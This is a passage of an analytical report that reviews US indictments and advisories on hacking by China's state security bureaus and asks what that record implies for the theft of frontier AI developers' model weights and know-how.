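# What the hacking record of China's state security bureaus implies for frontier AI developers

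## What are China's state security bureaus, and what counts as their targeting record?

The state security bureaus are the provincial and municipal arms of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service. Between 2017 and 2025, American prosecutors and allied governments published indictments and advisories accusing several bureaus, and hackers who worked for them, of breaking into companies, universities and government offices around the world. The bureaus' targeting record consists of the victims, industries and stolen material named in those documents. This record is also indirect evidence about the targeting of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, or models close to them.

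### The ministry and its bureaus

China formed the MSS in 1983 by merging the Central Investigation Department, which was the Communist Party's foreign intelligence arm, with parts of the police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS). *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) describes an agency that runs spies and penetrates governments abroad, and that also has police powers at home, where it hunts foreign agents and counters dissent. Its standing has grown under Xi Jinping. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, he used purges and reorganisations to make it the lead body in his campaign against espionage and infiltration.

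The Beijing headquarters has at least 20 numbered operational bureaus. Until a reorganisation in 2018 or 2019, the 6th collected scientific and technological intelligence and the 13th researched offensive and defensive hacking, partly through a public-facing body called the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. It is unknown which part of the present structure handles hacking. Joske and Jeon also think the ministry has probably created a bureau for data and AI research, to exploit the mass of data it gathers by hacking and surveillance. Their evidence includes a 2019 job advertisement from a research institute under an unnamed national ministry that they take to be the MSS.

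Every province has its own state security organ. *State security departments* (Joske, 2023) explains that ordinary provinces call it a "department", while Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, which are cities with provincial rank, call it a "bureau". The hacking cases concern these regional organs, and from here on "bureau" without a number means one of them. Because the provincial organs also have numbered bureaus, at least one analyst has mistakenly placed Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu bureau, in the ministry's own 6th Bureau.

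The regional organs carry out most of the system's foreign intelligence work. Joske estimates that together they have perhaps ten times as many staff as the central ministry. He told Kuo (2023), in *China’s State Security Departments and Nationwide System*, that they often hire locally, so he expects provinces with leading technical universities to have stronger hacking programmes. He said that as of 2023 nobody had publicly attributed a cyberattack to the central ministry itself. Governments and researchers had, however, traced intrusions to Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin.

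How tightly Beijing controls the bureaus' work is disputed. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck 2024) gives the fullest account. For the system's first seventeen years, local party committees chose the bureau chiefs and paid the salaries, while the ministry covered only operational costs, which were 3.5 per cent of spending at one city bureau in Guangxi. A reform in 2000 put city bureaus under their provincial superiors, and a second in about 2016–2017 gave the ministry control of the provincial bureaus' appointments, budgets and oversight. Schwarck concedes that direct evidence for the later reform is sparse, and relies on indirect evidence such as a 2019 article by the head of the Sichuan bureau and a September 2024 speech by the minister. He thinks the bureaus still take tasks from local governments as well, because they have kept their seats on local party commissions.

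By contrast, the security company Sekoia reports in *A three-beat waltz* that provincial departments enjoy "a large degree of autonomy" in their cyber operations. Both claims may be true, since a ministry can appoint a bureau chief and hold him accountable while letting him find his own hackers.

If a bureau acts on orders from Beijing, its victims point to national collection priorities, the subjects an intelligence service has been told to gather information on or has a standing interest in. If it chooses its own targets, it may be serving its province or buying whatever its contractors have. Much of the hacking also took place before the reform or spanned it. The Hainan campaign, for instance, ran from 2011 to 2018.

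### Who does the hacking

That campaign shows most clearly how the work is divided. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* that three officers of the Hainan bureau managed the hackers and linguists of Hainan Xiandun, a front company the bureau had set up to hide the state's role. They say that one employee, Wu Shurong, wrote malware, broke into networks and supervised other hackers. They also say that staff at several universities helped find recruits, and that one university in Hainan helped with the company's payroll and benefits and supplied a mailing address.

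A bureau can also hire a contractor, either a private company or a freelancer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes an exchange between Xu Zewei, who worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock, and an officer of the Shanghai bureau. On 19 February 2020, Xu confirmed that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer told him which researchers' mailboxes to open, and Xu afterwards reported that he had their contents. If the account is accurate, the officer was choosing which individual mailboxes to target.

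Other contractors steal first and look for a buyer later. The company i-Soon broke into some systems at the request of the MSS or the MPS and into others on its own initiative, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025). It sold or tried to sell the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, for roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox. Prosecutors say that two other hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, sold stolen data to a range of customers, only some of whom had ties to the Chinese government or military. A victim of these hackers may therefore have held nothing that any bureau had asked for.

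The central ministry seems to contribute tools and research. Kozy (2022), in *Adam Kozy Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that the 13th Bureau's role in China's market for software flaws gave the MSS better means of attack, and that provincial recruiters had drawn in leading figures from underground hacking groups. Recorded Future (2025), a commercial security firm, reached a similar view from its study of BIETA, a research body that it ties to the ministry. BIETA works on steganography, which hides data inside innocent-looking files. A bureau can hire outside talent and may get tools from Beijing, so the skill of its own staff is a poor guide to what it could bring against a well-defended company.

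### What kind of evidence the documents are

An indictment is a formal criminal charge. Federal prosecutors draft it and present it to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause that the accused committed the crime. The grand jury hears no defence. Probable cause is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction, and the Justice Department notes in its press releases that the charges are allegations. Still, prosecutors who sign an indictment must be ready to prove it in open court, and it usually contains more detail than any other public document, including names, dates and the substance of messages.

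Few of these cases reach trial, because most of the accused remain in China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called Xu Zewei's appearance in a Houston court a rare instance of a Chinese hacker coming before American judges. RIA Novosti's *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), citing court papers, reported that his jury trial was set for 6 July 2026. An American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu officer, of economic espionage crimes and attempting to steal trade secrets in November 2021. Indictments can also stay secret for a long time. A grand jury indicted Xu Zewei in November 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice disclosed it after his arrest in Milan.

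A sanctions notice from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control freezes any property the listed person has under US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to do business with him. Officials need only reason to believe that he meets the criteria in an executive order. They may rely on classified material, and no jury is involved. He can challenge the listing in court, but judges defer heavily to the Treasury. In January 2025 the office listed Yin Kecheng for hacking the Treasury, the department it belongs to.

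Joint cybersecurity advisories are technical warnings that help network defenders recognise and shut out an intruder. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) write many of them, often with allied agencies. The advisory that accompanied the Hainan indictment listed technical details, protective steps and "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as file names or server addresses that point to a particular group. An advisory's attribution, its claim about who was responsible, is an intelligence judgement that meets no legal standard, and readers seldom see the evidence behind it. Advisories are therefore more reliable on how the hackers got in than on who sent them.

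Private researchers work from similar traces and from open sources. They also coin most of the labels, such as APT ("advanced persistent threat") numbers, used for hacking groups before anyone knows who runs them. In May 2017 an anonymous group calling itself Intrusion Truth identified Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, as the company behind APT3. Recorded Future then concluded from its own open-source work that Boyusec was acting for the MSS. Such firms often write "almost certainly" to express their analysts' confidence, which no court has tested.

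### Three grades of link to the MSS

The accusations differ a good deal in how firmly they connect a hack to the ministry. Three grades capture most of the difference:

- Grade one: prosecutors charge an MSS officer by name, or name a company as a bureau's front. The Hainan case belongs here.
- Grade two: prosecutors charge hackers who, they say, acted for a bureau or "in association with" it, but charge no MSS officer. Xu Zewei's case is one; the 2018 indictment of two members of APT10, which ties them to the Tianjin bureau, is another.
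- Grade three: the link depends on a government advisory or public statement, or on private researchers, as with APT3.

i-Soon is an awkward fit. The two officers charged alongside its staff belong to the MPS, so the case is not grade one for the MSS, and grade two suits only the work that i-Soon did at an MSS bureau's request. For the data it stole on speculation, the ministry was at most a customer.

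A link's grade can also change. The link between the MSS and HAFNIUM, a mass break-in to Microsoft email servers, became grade three in July 2021, when the United States and its partners blamed the MSS in a public statement. It became grade two four years later, when prosecutors unsealed the charges against Xu Zewei and named the Shanghai bureau.

The grades measure only the connection to the ministry. A grade-one accusation may still be unproven, and it does not necessarily show that anyone ordered a particular theft. The exchange between Xu and his officer is unusually specific evidence of an order, but it comes from a grade-two case.

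### What an AI developer holds

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the asset that gets the most attention. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or train it further without the developer's permission. Weights cost a lot to produce but take up little space. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

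Training know-how is harder to define. It consists of the unpublished methods, data recipes and experimental results, including failures, that a developer needs to build a model. Some of it is in documents and internal messages, and some is only in employees' heads. Someone who steals it may be able to build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. Source code overlaps with know-how because the programs that prepare data and run training contain many of the methods, but it also includes the software that serves models to customers and controls access to them.

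People and organisations give AI models their contracts, code, medical worries and draft policies. If a developer keeps these conversations, they are more like the mailboxes that i-Soon sold than like a trade secret. Developers also hold designs for custom processors, layouts of computing clusters, and details of data centre sites, power supply and expansion plans. This information could help a rival build its own chips and data centres, or help a saboteur find a weak point.

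### The inference under test

The argument that the bureaus would seek AI assets, and could obtain them, rests on their hacking record. Hackers working for the bureaus stole from aviation, defence, maritime, biomedical and technology organisations, among others. They got in through deceptive emails, stolen passwords, flaws in widely used server software and suppliers' access. AI models and research are valuable for similar reasons and sit on networks with some of the same weaknesses.

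That argument combines claims about motive, capability and opportunity, each of which could be true or false separately. The claim about motive is that a bureau, or a contractor hoping to sell to one, would want what an AI developer has. Past victims are evidence about motive, though an imperfect sample, as Kuo's interview with Joske shows. The claim about capability is that the bureaus and their contractors have the skills, tools and people for the job. The claim about opportunity is that the developer's defences, suppliers or staff leave an opening that those skills can exploit. A break-in at a university's mail server is weak evidence that attackers could reach the machines that hold a model's weights.

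The last claim concerns how a thief could use a stolen asset. Running stolen weights for many users takes many suitable chips, and know-how is worth little without engineers who can apply it.

A theft would give China a working copy of a frontier model only if all four claims hold, so that outcome can be no more probable than the least probable claim. The indictments mostly provide evidence of motive and capability. They contain almost no evidence of use, partly because prosecutors charging economic espionage must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but need not show that it did.

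## Whom did the bureaus hack, according to the indictments and advisories?

Between November 2017 and July 2025, American prosecutors made public nine sets of charges related to hacking by the bureaus. The victims include jet-engine makers, vaccine researchers, defence contractors and Hong Kong politicians, and two of the victims worked on artificial intelligence. The table below has a row for each case, and everything in it is an allegation. The March 2025 charges against i-Soon and against two members of the hacking group APT27 share a row because prosecutors announced them together and one of the two men sold stolen data through i-Soon.

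| Made public | Bureau and case | Years of alleged conduct | Sectors | Stolen material named | Grade of link to the MSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | No bureau named (Boyusec, APT3) | 2011–2017 | Finance, engineering, satellite navigation | Business data, an economist's emails, navigation technology | Three; the charges do not mention the MSS |
| Oct 2018 | Jiangsu | 2010–2015 | Aerospace, gas turbines, technology | Data on an airliner engine, other commercial information | One |
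| Dec 2018 | Tianjin (APT10) | 2006–2018 | IT services, aviation and space, electronics, biotechnology, energy, US Navy | Technical and business data, personal details of Navy staff | Two |
| July 2020 | Guangdong (Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi) | 2009–2020 | Software, games, engineering, medicine, defence, dissidents | Source code, drug structures, turbine drawings, weapons data, emails | Two |
| Sept 2020 | No bureau named (Chengdu 404, APT41) | About 2014–2020 | Software, games, hardware, telecoms, universities, Hong Kong activists | Source code, code-signing certificates, customer data | Three; rests on a defendant's boast |
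| July 2021 | Hainan (APT40) | 2011–2018, with a conspiracy from 2009 | Maritime research, defence, aviation, biomedicine, universities, governments | Submarine and vehicle technology, chemical formulas, genetic-sequencing technology | One |
| Mar 2024 | Hubei (APT31) | 2010–2024 | Politics, dissidents, defence, IT, telecoms, finance, law, research | Emails, call records, trade secrets (few specifics) | One |
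| Mar 2025 | Many bureaus as customers (i-Soon, APT27) | i-Soon 2016–2023; APT27 2013–2024 | Dissidents, press, religion, governments, technology, defence, health | Email inboxes, documents on weapons and warships | Two for i-Soon's commissioned work; otherwise a customer at most |
| July 2025 | Shanghai (Hafnium, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu) | 2020–2021 | Universities, COVID-19 research, law | Researchers' mailboxes, a law firm's emails | Two |

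### Where the link to the ministry is weak

In the Boyusec case, prosecutors charged three men from a Guangzhou security company with stealing business data but did not say who might have wanted it. Only private researchers have connected the case to the MSS.

The evidence linking Chengdu 404 to the MSS is only slightly firmer. Prosecutors charged no intelligence officer. Their evidence of a connection is that one defendant told a colleague he was very close to the MSS and that it would protect him unless something very big happened. A hacker has reasons to exaggerate such ties, and even if he was telling the truth, the ministry may not have picked his victims.

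The Justice Department's *Indictment* of the two APT27 members, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, presents money as the main motive. Prosecutors allege that Yin hacked to pay for personal items, that Zhou discussed prices for the stolen data, and that a former member of the Chinese army worked with them. The MSS appears in it as a customer of i-Soon, which resold some of what Yin took.

The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon's staff traces the attacks on a New York newspaper and on a dissident living in the United States to two police officers, from Chengdu and Shenzhen, rather than to anyone at the MSS.

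The Guangdong case has a different weakness, because Li and Dong hacked for their own profit as well as for the bureau. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020) does not identify which of the 25 numbered victims they hacked for the bureau and which for money, and one of the two AI victims is among the 25. Still, the case contains some of the best evidence of an MSS officer helping a hacker. When Li could not get into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, a Guangdong bureau officer gave him a zero-day (an attack on a software flaw still unknown to the maker) for a popular web browser.

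The Hubei case gets grade one because prosecutors name Wuhan XRZ as a front company that the bureau set up in about 2010. They charged seven hackers but no MSS officers, although the Justice Department alleges that the same group included dozens of identified MSS officers, contractors and support staff.

### What the hackers took

The Jiangsu case has the narrowest focus. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, the bureau's hackers concentrated on the technology of one turbofan engine for airliners from January 2010 to May 2015. A French manufacturer was developing the engine with an American partner. The hackers broke into the French company with help from two of its employees in Suzhou. They also broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. A Chinese state-owned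 company was working on a comparable engine at the time. Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, reported that prosecutors counted 13 hacked companies.

Other bureaus' hacking of aviation targets was less focused. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that the Tianjin hackers stole from seven companies in aviation, space or satellite technology, and from two NASA centres. The Hainan hackers took data on fire-suppression systems from an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey. They also planted malware on a server that an American airline used to manage communication between flight crews and the ground.

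In defence, the Hainan hackers mainly sought maritime research. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) describes the theft of research on US Navy submarines and submarine-launched missiles from a contractor in Virginia, and of underwater acoustics research from a Californian university. It also describes contacts between one of the bureau's officers and institutes that design submarines for a Chinese state shipbuilder. Li and Dong took a wider range of information from defence contractors, including material on military satellites, battlefield communications, lasers, high-powered microwaves and a system for countering chemical weapons.

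Seven American universities are on the Hainan list, six of them partly for their maritime research. The hackers also used universities to reach other victims. In September 2017 they used the hijacked email account of a laboratory director in Hawaii to send malicious messages to his colleagues and to similar laboratories at four other universities. A university may therefore be on a victim list because it held something a bureau wanted, or only because other targets would trust email sent from it.

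The hackers' choice of medical targets followed current outbreaks. The Hainan hackers repeatedly broke into a research facility in California and Florida that had begun to publicise its work on an Ebola vaccine. They then got into the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and searched its network for that facility's name. Li had already taken chemical structures and test results from two drug companies before the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, he looked for weaknesses at a Maryland biotechnology firm less than a week after it announced research on a possible COVID-19 vaccine. Within weeks, Xu Zewei was reading COVID-19 researchers' email for the Shanghai bureau.

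Much of the Hubei indictment concerns political targets. Prosecutors say the hackers sent more than 10,000 emails to senior American officials and their advisers between June and September 2018. The messages looked like news articles and sent information about the reader's location and devices back to the hackers. In 2021 the group tried the same method on an international alliance of legislators critical of China, including all its EU members, and on 43 British parliamentary accounts. Li and Dong gave the MSS the passwords of a Hong Kong community organiser, a pastor in Xi'an and a former Tiananmen protester. i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses inside China that had been used to visit the website of the New York newspaper it had hacked.

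The bureaus' hackers also broke into companies that run other organisations' computers. The Tianjin campaign reached clients of such providers in at least 12 countries, among them a bank, a mining company and a biotechnology company. The Hubei hackers got into seven providers between 2017 and 2019. Through one in California, they spread malware to as many as seven customers' networks, including that of an engineering company in the nuclear power industry. These providers were probably valuable mainly for the access they gave to their customers' networks.

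Some thefts don't fit under any sector heading. In December 2017 the Hainan hackers stole from a Malaysian rail corporation while a Chinese state company was seeking a multibillion-dollar high-speed rail contract from it. A week later they stole from a Malaysian political party that would have had a say in the decision. They also took Cambodian government papers about talks with China over the Mekong River, and hundreds of chemical formulas from a Swiss company whose products include marine paint.

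### Counting the sectors

In the table below, a case counts once for a sector if prosecutors describe at least one victim in that sector, whether the hackers broke into its network, tried to, or only scouted it. One victim may count in two sectors. The third column counts only the three cases with a grade-one link (Jiangsu, Hainan and Hubei).

| Sector | Cases, out of 9 | Grade-one cases, out of 3 | Which cases |
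|---|---|---|---|
| Software and technology firms | 8 | 3 | All except Shanghai |
| Biomedicine and health | 6 | 2 | Tianjin, Guangdong, Hainan, Hubei, i-Soon/APT27, Shanghai |
| Aerospace | 5 | 3 | Jiangsu, Tianjin, Guangdong, Hainan, Hubei |
| Defence | 5 | 2 | Tianjin, Guangdong, Hainan, Hubei, i-Soon/APT27 |
| Universities | 5 | 2 | Chengdu 404, Hainan, Hubei, i-Soon/APT27, Shanghai |
| Politics and dissidents | 5 | 2 | Guangdong, Chengdu 404, Hainan, Hubei, i-Soon/APT27 |
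| Cloud and IT services | 3 | 1 | Tianjin, Hubei, i-Soon/APT27 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | 1 | Guangdong, Hubei |
| Semiconductors and processors | 1 | 0 | Tianjin |

Several entries are judgement calls. "Cloud and IT services" covers companies that manage or host systems for other organisations. It excludes domain registrars, which sell website addresses. The Jiangsu hackers also broke into registrars, and counting them would raise that total to four. Chengdu 404's victims included makers of computer hardware, but prosecutors do not describe them as chip companies, so they count only as technology firms. Hainan is listed under politics only because of the one Malaysian party. The i-Soon/APT27 row includes universities because the U.S. Department of Justice lists them among APT27's targets. Fortune (2025) also reported a research university among i-Soon's targets.

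The totals are good evidence that the bureaus hacked a broad range of targets. Biomedicine, aerospace, defence, universities and politics each appear in at least five cases, involving different bureaus and hackers, so it would be hard to attribute any of them to one contractor's preferences. The first row is less informative than it seems, because "technology firm" covers everything from a maker of satellite-navigation equipment to a games studio.

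The totals are a poor guide to the bureaus' priorities. A case with three named companies counts as much as one with hundreds, and the numbered victims in the Guangdong indictment are, according to prosecutors, only a small percentage of the total. The sample is also skewed. American victims dominate because American prosecutors wrote the charges, and prosecutors can charge a break-in only if someone notices it, investigators identify the hacker, and the government is willing to reveal how it knows.

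A low total is therefore weak evidence of low interest, especially for AI, because most of the alleged hacking took place before late 2022, when ChatGPT's release drew wide attention to large AI models. Only the Hubei, i-Soon and APT27 allegations extend into 2023 or later.

### The Virginia laboratory and the British cancer firm

One of the AI victims, "a machine learning laboratory based in Virginia", appears in a single line of the Hubei indictment. The Justice Department lists it under the research industry, among organisations to which the hackers "gained access" between at least 2010 and November 2023. Prosecutors are therefore alleging a successful break-in. The wording is probably deliberate, because elsewhere in the document they use "targeted" for people who were only sent malicious emails.

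The break-in at the laboratory could have happened at any time in almost fourteen years. Prosecutors do not describe how the hackers got in, how long they stayed or whether they took anything. None of the 37 specific acts they list in support of the first charge mentions the laboratory. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* also omits it, and gives defence contractors, managed service providers and a supplier of 5G equipment as examples.

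The missing date matters because a machine learning laboratory would have held academic code and modest datasets in 2012, but by 2023 it might have held something much closer to what a frontier developer has. It is also unclear who ran the laboratory, which could have been a university group, a company's research arm or a unit working for the government.

There is also no sign that the hackers chose the laboratory for its machine learning. The same paragraph of the indictment includes an apparel company, an advertising agency and a steel company. The Hubei group broke into so many kinds of organisation that the inclusion of one laboratory is little evidence of what the bureau wanted. Still, because this is a grade-one case, the line supports the limited conclusion that hackers working for a bureau got into the network of an organisation whose business was machine learning.

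The other AI victim, a British "artificial intelligence and cancer research firm", is Victim 25, the last on the list in the Guangdong indictment. Prosecutors allege that Li and Dong compromised its network in April 2020 and that, on about 1 April, Li used a web shell he had placed there. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a server remotely. The web shell's redacted address contains the word "confluence", a widely used program for sharing internal documents. Such a server might well hold research notes, but prosecutors do not say what Li saw. BreakingNews.ie, an Irish news site, reported that Britain condemned the hackers, but did not name the firm either.

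Prosecutors allege no theft from this firm either. They specify what the hackers stole from eight of the twelve overseas victims. For the other four, including the British firm, they say only that the hackers compromised the network and, in one case, looked around. Perhaps the hackers took nothing, or investigators could not establish what they took.

Medicine is a more likely reason than AI for the choice of this firm. In the first half of 2020, Li searched for weaknesses at several companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments or tests, and in June he scouted a Massachusetts biotechnology firm that specialised in cancer. But prosecutors say that Li and Dong typically stole whatever a victim was best known for, such as source code from software companies and drug designs from drug companies. If they did the same at the British firm, they would have looked for its models, data or research.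 It is unknown whether they would have passed these to the bureau or sold them to a private buyer.

No victim in the nine cases is described as a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds large general-purpose models.

### Processors, source code and robots

The charges contain more about the things that surround AI models. Processors appear only once, in the Tianjin case against the APT10 hackers. The Justice Department says these hackers got into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in a campaign that began in about 2006, and it names computer processor technology among the fields involved. It describes some victims as having lost information, and more than 25 other technology companies only as having had their computers accessed. It mentions processor technology only when describing the second group, so the charge is much clearer about access than about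 the theft of any chip design.

Source code is a far more common target. The Justice Department alleges that Li and Dong took it from at least six companies: an American software firm, a Californian games company, a medical device maker, a German construction software company, a Belgian engineering software company and an Australian defence contractor. They took the code for two games, one of which had not yet been released. From the medical device maker they also took the algorithms its devices depend on. That company had a Chinese manufacturing partner at about that time and had carefully kept the code and algorithms from that partner.

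These thefts are the closest match in the nine cases to the theft of training code, but there is little evidence that a bureau wanted them. After taking code from the American software firm in 2017, Li emailed its staff and demanded $15,000 in cryptocurrency to keep it off the internet. Stolen game code also looks more like something to sell privately. In the Chengdu 404 case, where source code is just as prominent, prosecutors describe ransomware and the use of victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Whoever the thefts were for, they show that hackers who also work for the state can find and steal a company's code.

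The Hainan case provides better evidence of what a bureau wanted, because it combines a grade-one link, a named technical subject and an alleged purpose. In December 2014 the hackers sent deceptive emails to four people connected with a robotics programme at a Pennsylvania university. Ten days later they installed a tool for moving through the university's network, which the Justice Department alleges they did to steal trade secrets about autonomous vehicles. A year later they were reading the university's internal emails, and in August 2016 they planted more malware. Autonomous vehicles depend on software for perception and decision-making, so this is the closest that any bureau's alleged purpose comes to AI research. But the programme also worked on maritime craft, which would have suited the Hainan bureau's long interest in the sea.

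### What the advisories add

Four government advisories describe targets more broadly, and none lists AI as a targeted sector. The first, which CISA published with the FBI in September 2020, is about hackers affiliated with the MSS. Its list of industries comes from the Guangdong indictment of two months earlier, so the advisory does not independently confirm that those industries were targeted.

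In July 2021, on the day the Justice Department announced the Hainan charges, American agencies released a general advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hacking. It lists managed service providers, semiconductor companies, defence contractors, universities and medical institutions as targets. This is the clearest official statement that Chinese state hackers pursue chip companies, a sector that appears in only one of the nine cases. But the advisory covers the army's hackers as well as the ministry's and does not show which of them targeted chip companies, so it does not change the count above.

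Australia's cyber security agency led the third advisory, published in July 2024 with partners in seven other countries. It describes two break-ins at unnamed Australian organisations in 2022 by APT40, the group behind the Hainan case. The advisory is good evidence that the group kept working after the 2021 indictment, but it doesn't show whether the group's interests had changed.

The last is an advisory from August 2025, in which agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries named three Chinese companies that they said supplied products and services to both the army and the MSS. It lists telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks as targets. Information from telecoms companies and hotels can reveal where people go and whom they talk to, so these targets suggest traditional espionage more than theft of technology. Because the three companies supplied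 both services, we cannot use the advisory to attribute any particular victim to the MSS.

### What became of the accused

In the nine cases, prosecutors charged 47 Chinese nationals. Five were MSS officers (three from Hainan and two from Jiangsu), and two were police officers. The rest were hackers, managers, sales staff and the two employees at the French company's Suzhou office. Nearly all remain in China, beyond prosecutors' reach.

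The exception is Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited to the United States in April 2026 to stand trial in Houston. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large when prosecutors unsealed the case. The Chengdu 404 investigation also led Malaysian police to arrest two businessmen accused of profiting from the hacking of games companies, though neither was accused of working for a bureau.

The United States has used rewards and sanctions against the others. The FBI put Li and Dong on a wanted poster titled *China MSS Guangdong State Security Department Hackers*. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the Hubei group and the same amount for information on the ten people charged in the i-Soon case. It also offered up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Yin and Zhou. The Treasury sanctioned Yin, Zhou, Zhou's company, and two of the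 Hubei defendants. According to the Justice Department, i-Soon's employees continued their work even though they understood it could bring American sanctions and criminal charges.

Few of the accused have come to court, so defence lawyers have had almost no chance to challenge the victim lists. A trial might force prosecutors to explain what evidence they have that the hackers broke into a particular network, and what was taken. Without one, the public may never learn more about victims such as the Virginia laboratory than the indictment's brief description.

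## Do the targets follow China's technology plans?

Analysts often explain the bureaus' choice of victims by pointing to China's industrial plans. The Strategist's *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next* (2026), an article on an Australian think tank's site, advises defenders to read the five-year plan to learn where hackers are likely to concentrate. It argues that sustained spying on aerospace, healthcare, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors followed earlier plans for those industries, and that the consistency "suggests more than coincidence". Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike had already called one five-year plan "effectively a road-map" of China's targets, according to CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*. CrowdStrike has also linked thefts from technology companies to Beijing's ambitions in AI. If the claim is right,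 a technology's place in state policy is good evidence that the bureaus want it.

### The plans beside the victims

The best-known plan is *Made in China 2025*, which China's State Council issued on 8 May 2015 to make Chinese manufacturers more competitive and less dependent on foreign goods. Engineering360's *China Announces 10-year Plan for Manufacturing* (2015) lists the ten sectors in the first column below. For each sector, the second column gives the closest match among the victims and stolen material in the nine cases.

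| Sector in Made in China 2025 | Nearest victims or stolen material | Match |
|---|---|---|
| New information technology | Software and technology firms in eight cases, including a 5G supplier | Yes |
| Numerical control tools and robotics | A university robotics programme (Hainan) | Yes |
| Aerospace equipment | Makers of jet-engine parts, satellite firms, NASA centres | Yes |
| Ocean engineering equipment and high-tech ships | Submarine and underwater acoustics research (Hainan) | Yes, though mostly naval |
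| Railway equipment | A Malaysian rail corporation (Hainan) | Doubtful |
| Energy-saving and new energy vehicles | Autonomous vehicle research (Hainan) | Doubtful |
| Power equipment | Gas turbines, solar energy, nuclear engineering | Yes |
| New materials | A Swiss company's chemical formulas (Hainan) | Yes |
| Biological medicine and medical devices | Drug, vaccine and device developers in six cases | Yes |
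| Agricultural machinery | No clear example | No |

Seven sectors clearly match the plan. The other two are doubtful and depend on how loosely one reads it, because an autonomous vehicle need not be electric and the rail corporation bought trains rather than making them.

However, many victims belong to none of the ten sectors in the table. The Hubei hackers broke into an apparel company and an advertising agency, the Tianjin hackers reached a bank and a mining company, and the Shanghai hackers took a law firm's emails. Games studios, newspapers, pastors and dissidents also fall outside these sectors.

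In eight of the nine rows of the case table, the alleged hacking also began before the State Council issued *Made in China 2025* in May 2015, so the plan cannot have prompted it. Fortune's *The U.S. Ratchets Up Fight Over ‘China 2025’* (2018) linked the plan to the theft of jet-engine technology by the Jiangsu bureau's hackers, but that campaign started more than five years before the plan and ended in the month it was issued.

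China's earlier plans give the claim only weak support, because they are very broad and some plan precedes almost any theft. CKGSB's *Made in China 2025*, an article from a Chinese business school, traces the policy of that name to a 2006 science and technology programme that aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology by at least 30 per cent. The five-year plans for 2011–2015 and 2016–2020 both made green energy a priority, according to Small Wars Journal, and the Guangdong hackers' targets included solar energy firms. But the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016) classes "a vast array of new technologies" as strategic, according to the introduction by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation.

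### How much a match proves

The Strategist gives no figure for how much of advanced industry the plans cover, and that figure is needed to judge whether the targets match the plans more often than chance predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the plans cover 70 per cent of research-intensive firms. A hacker who chose 20 such firms at random would hit 14 in priority sectors on average, so a 70 per cent match would be no more than chance predicts.

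If a thief who follows the plans picks a priority firm 90 per cent of the time, each match multiplies the odds that he is following them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each victim outside the plans multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.3, or one third. It therefore takes more than four matches to offset one miss, and the nine cases contain many misses. Even this calculation overstates the support for the claim, because it treats every victim as a separate choice, whereas the 13 companies in the Jiangsu case were mostly the result of one decision to go after one engine.

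Loose matching makes the problem worse. CyberVista's *Why Corporate Leaders Should Read China's Five Year Plan* discusses the breaches of the American health insurers Anthem and Premera and of the US government's personnel office. It suggests as one leading hypothesis that China wanted to learn how to build a large database, because the five-year plan included a goal of near-universal health insurance. An analyst who matched targets this loosely could connect nearly any company to a plan, which would push the 70 per cent in the example towards 100.

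Plans and thefts could also coincide without either guiding the other. Chinese officials write plans for fields in which the country lags, and those are the fields in which foreign companies have the most worth stealing. The plans may still be useful for predicting thefts they did not cause. But a forecast that covers most advanced industries gives a company little reason to think it is more at risk than other companies in those industries.

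A better test would be whether hackers changed targets after the priorities changed. The Strategist gives one example. The plan for 2016–2020 prioritised 5G, and hackers aligned with the Chinese state later targeted telecoms companies for 5G data. This suggests that the hackers followed the plan, but telecoms companies everywhere were developing 5G in those years, and the article does not compare hacking of the industry before and after the plan.

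### Evidence of purpose

A match with a narrower target is much stronger evidence. If only 1 per cent of firms are connected to a particular Chinese project, a single match multiplies the odds by 90 instead of 1.3 under the same assumptions.

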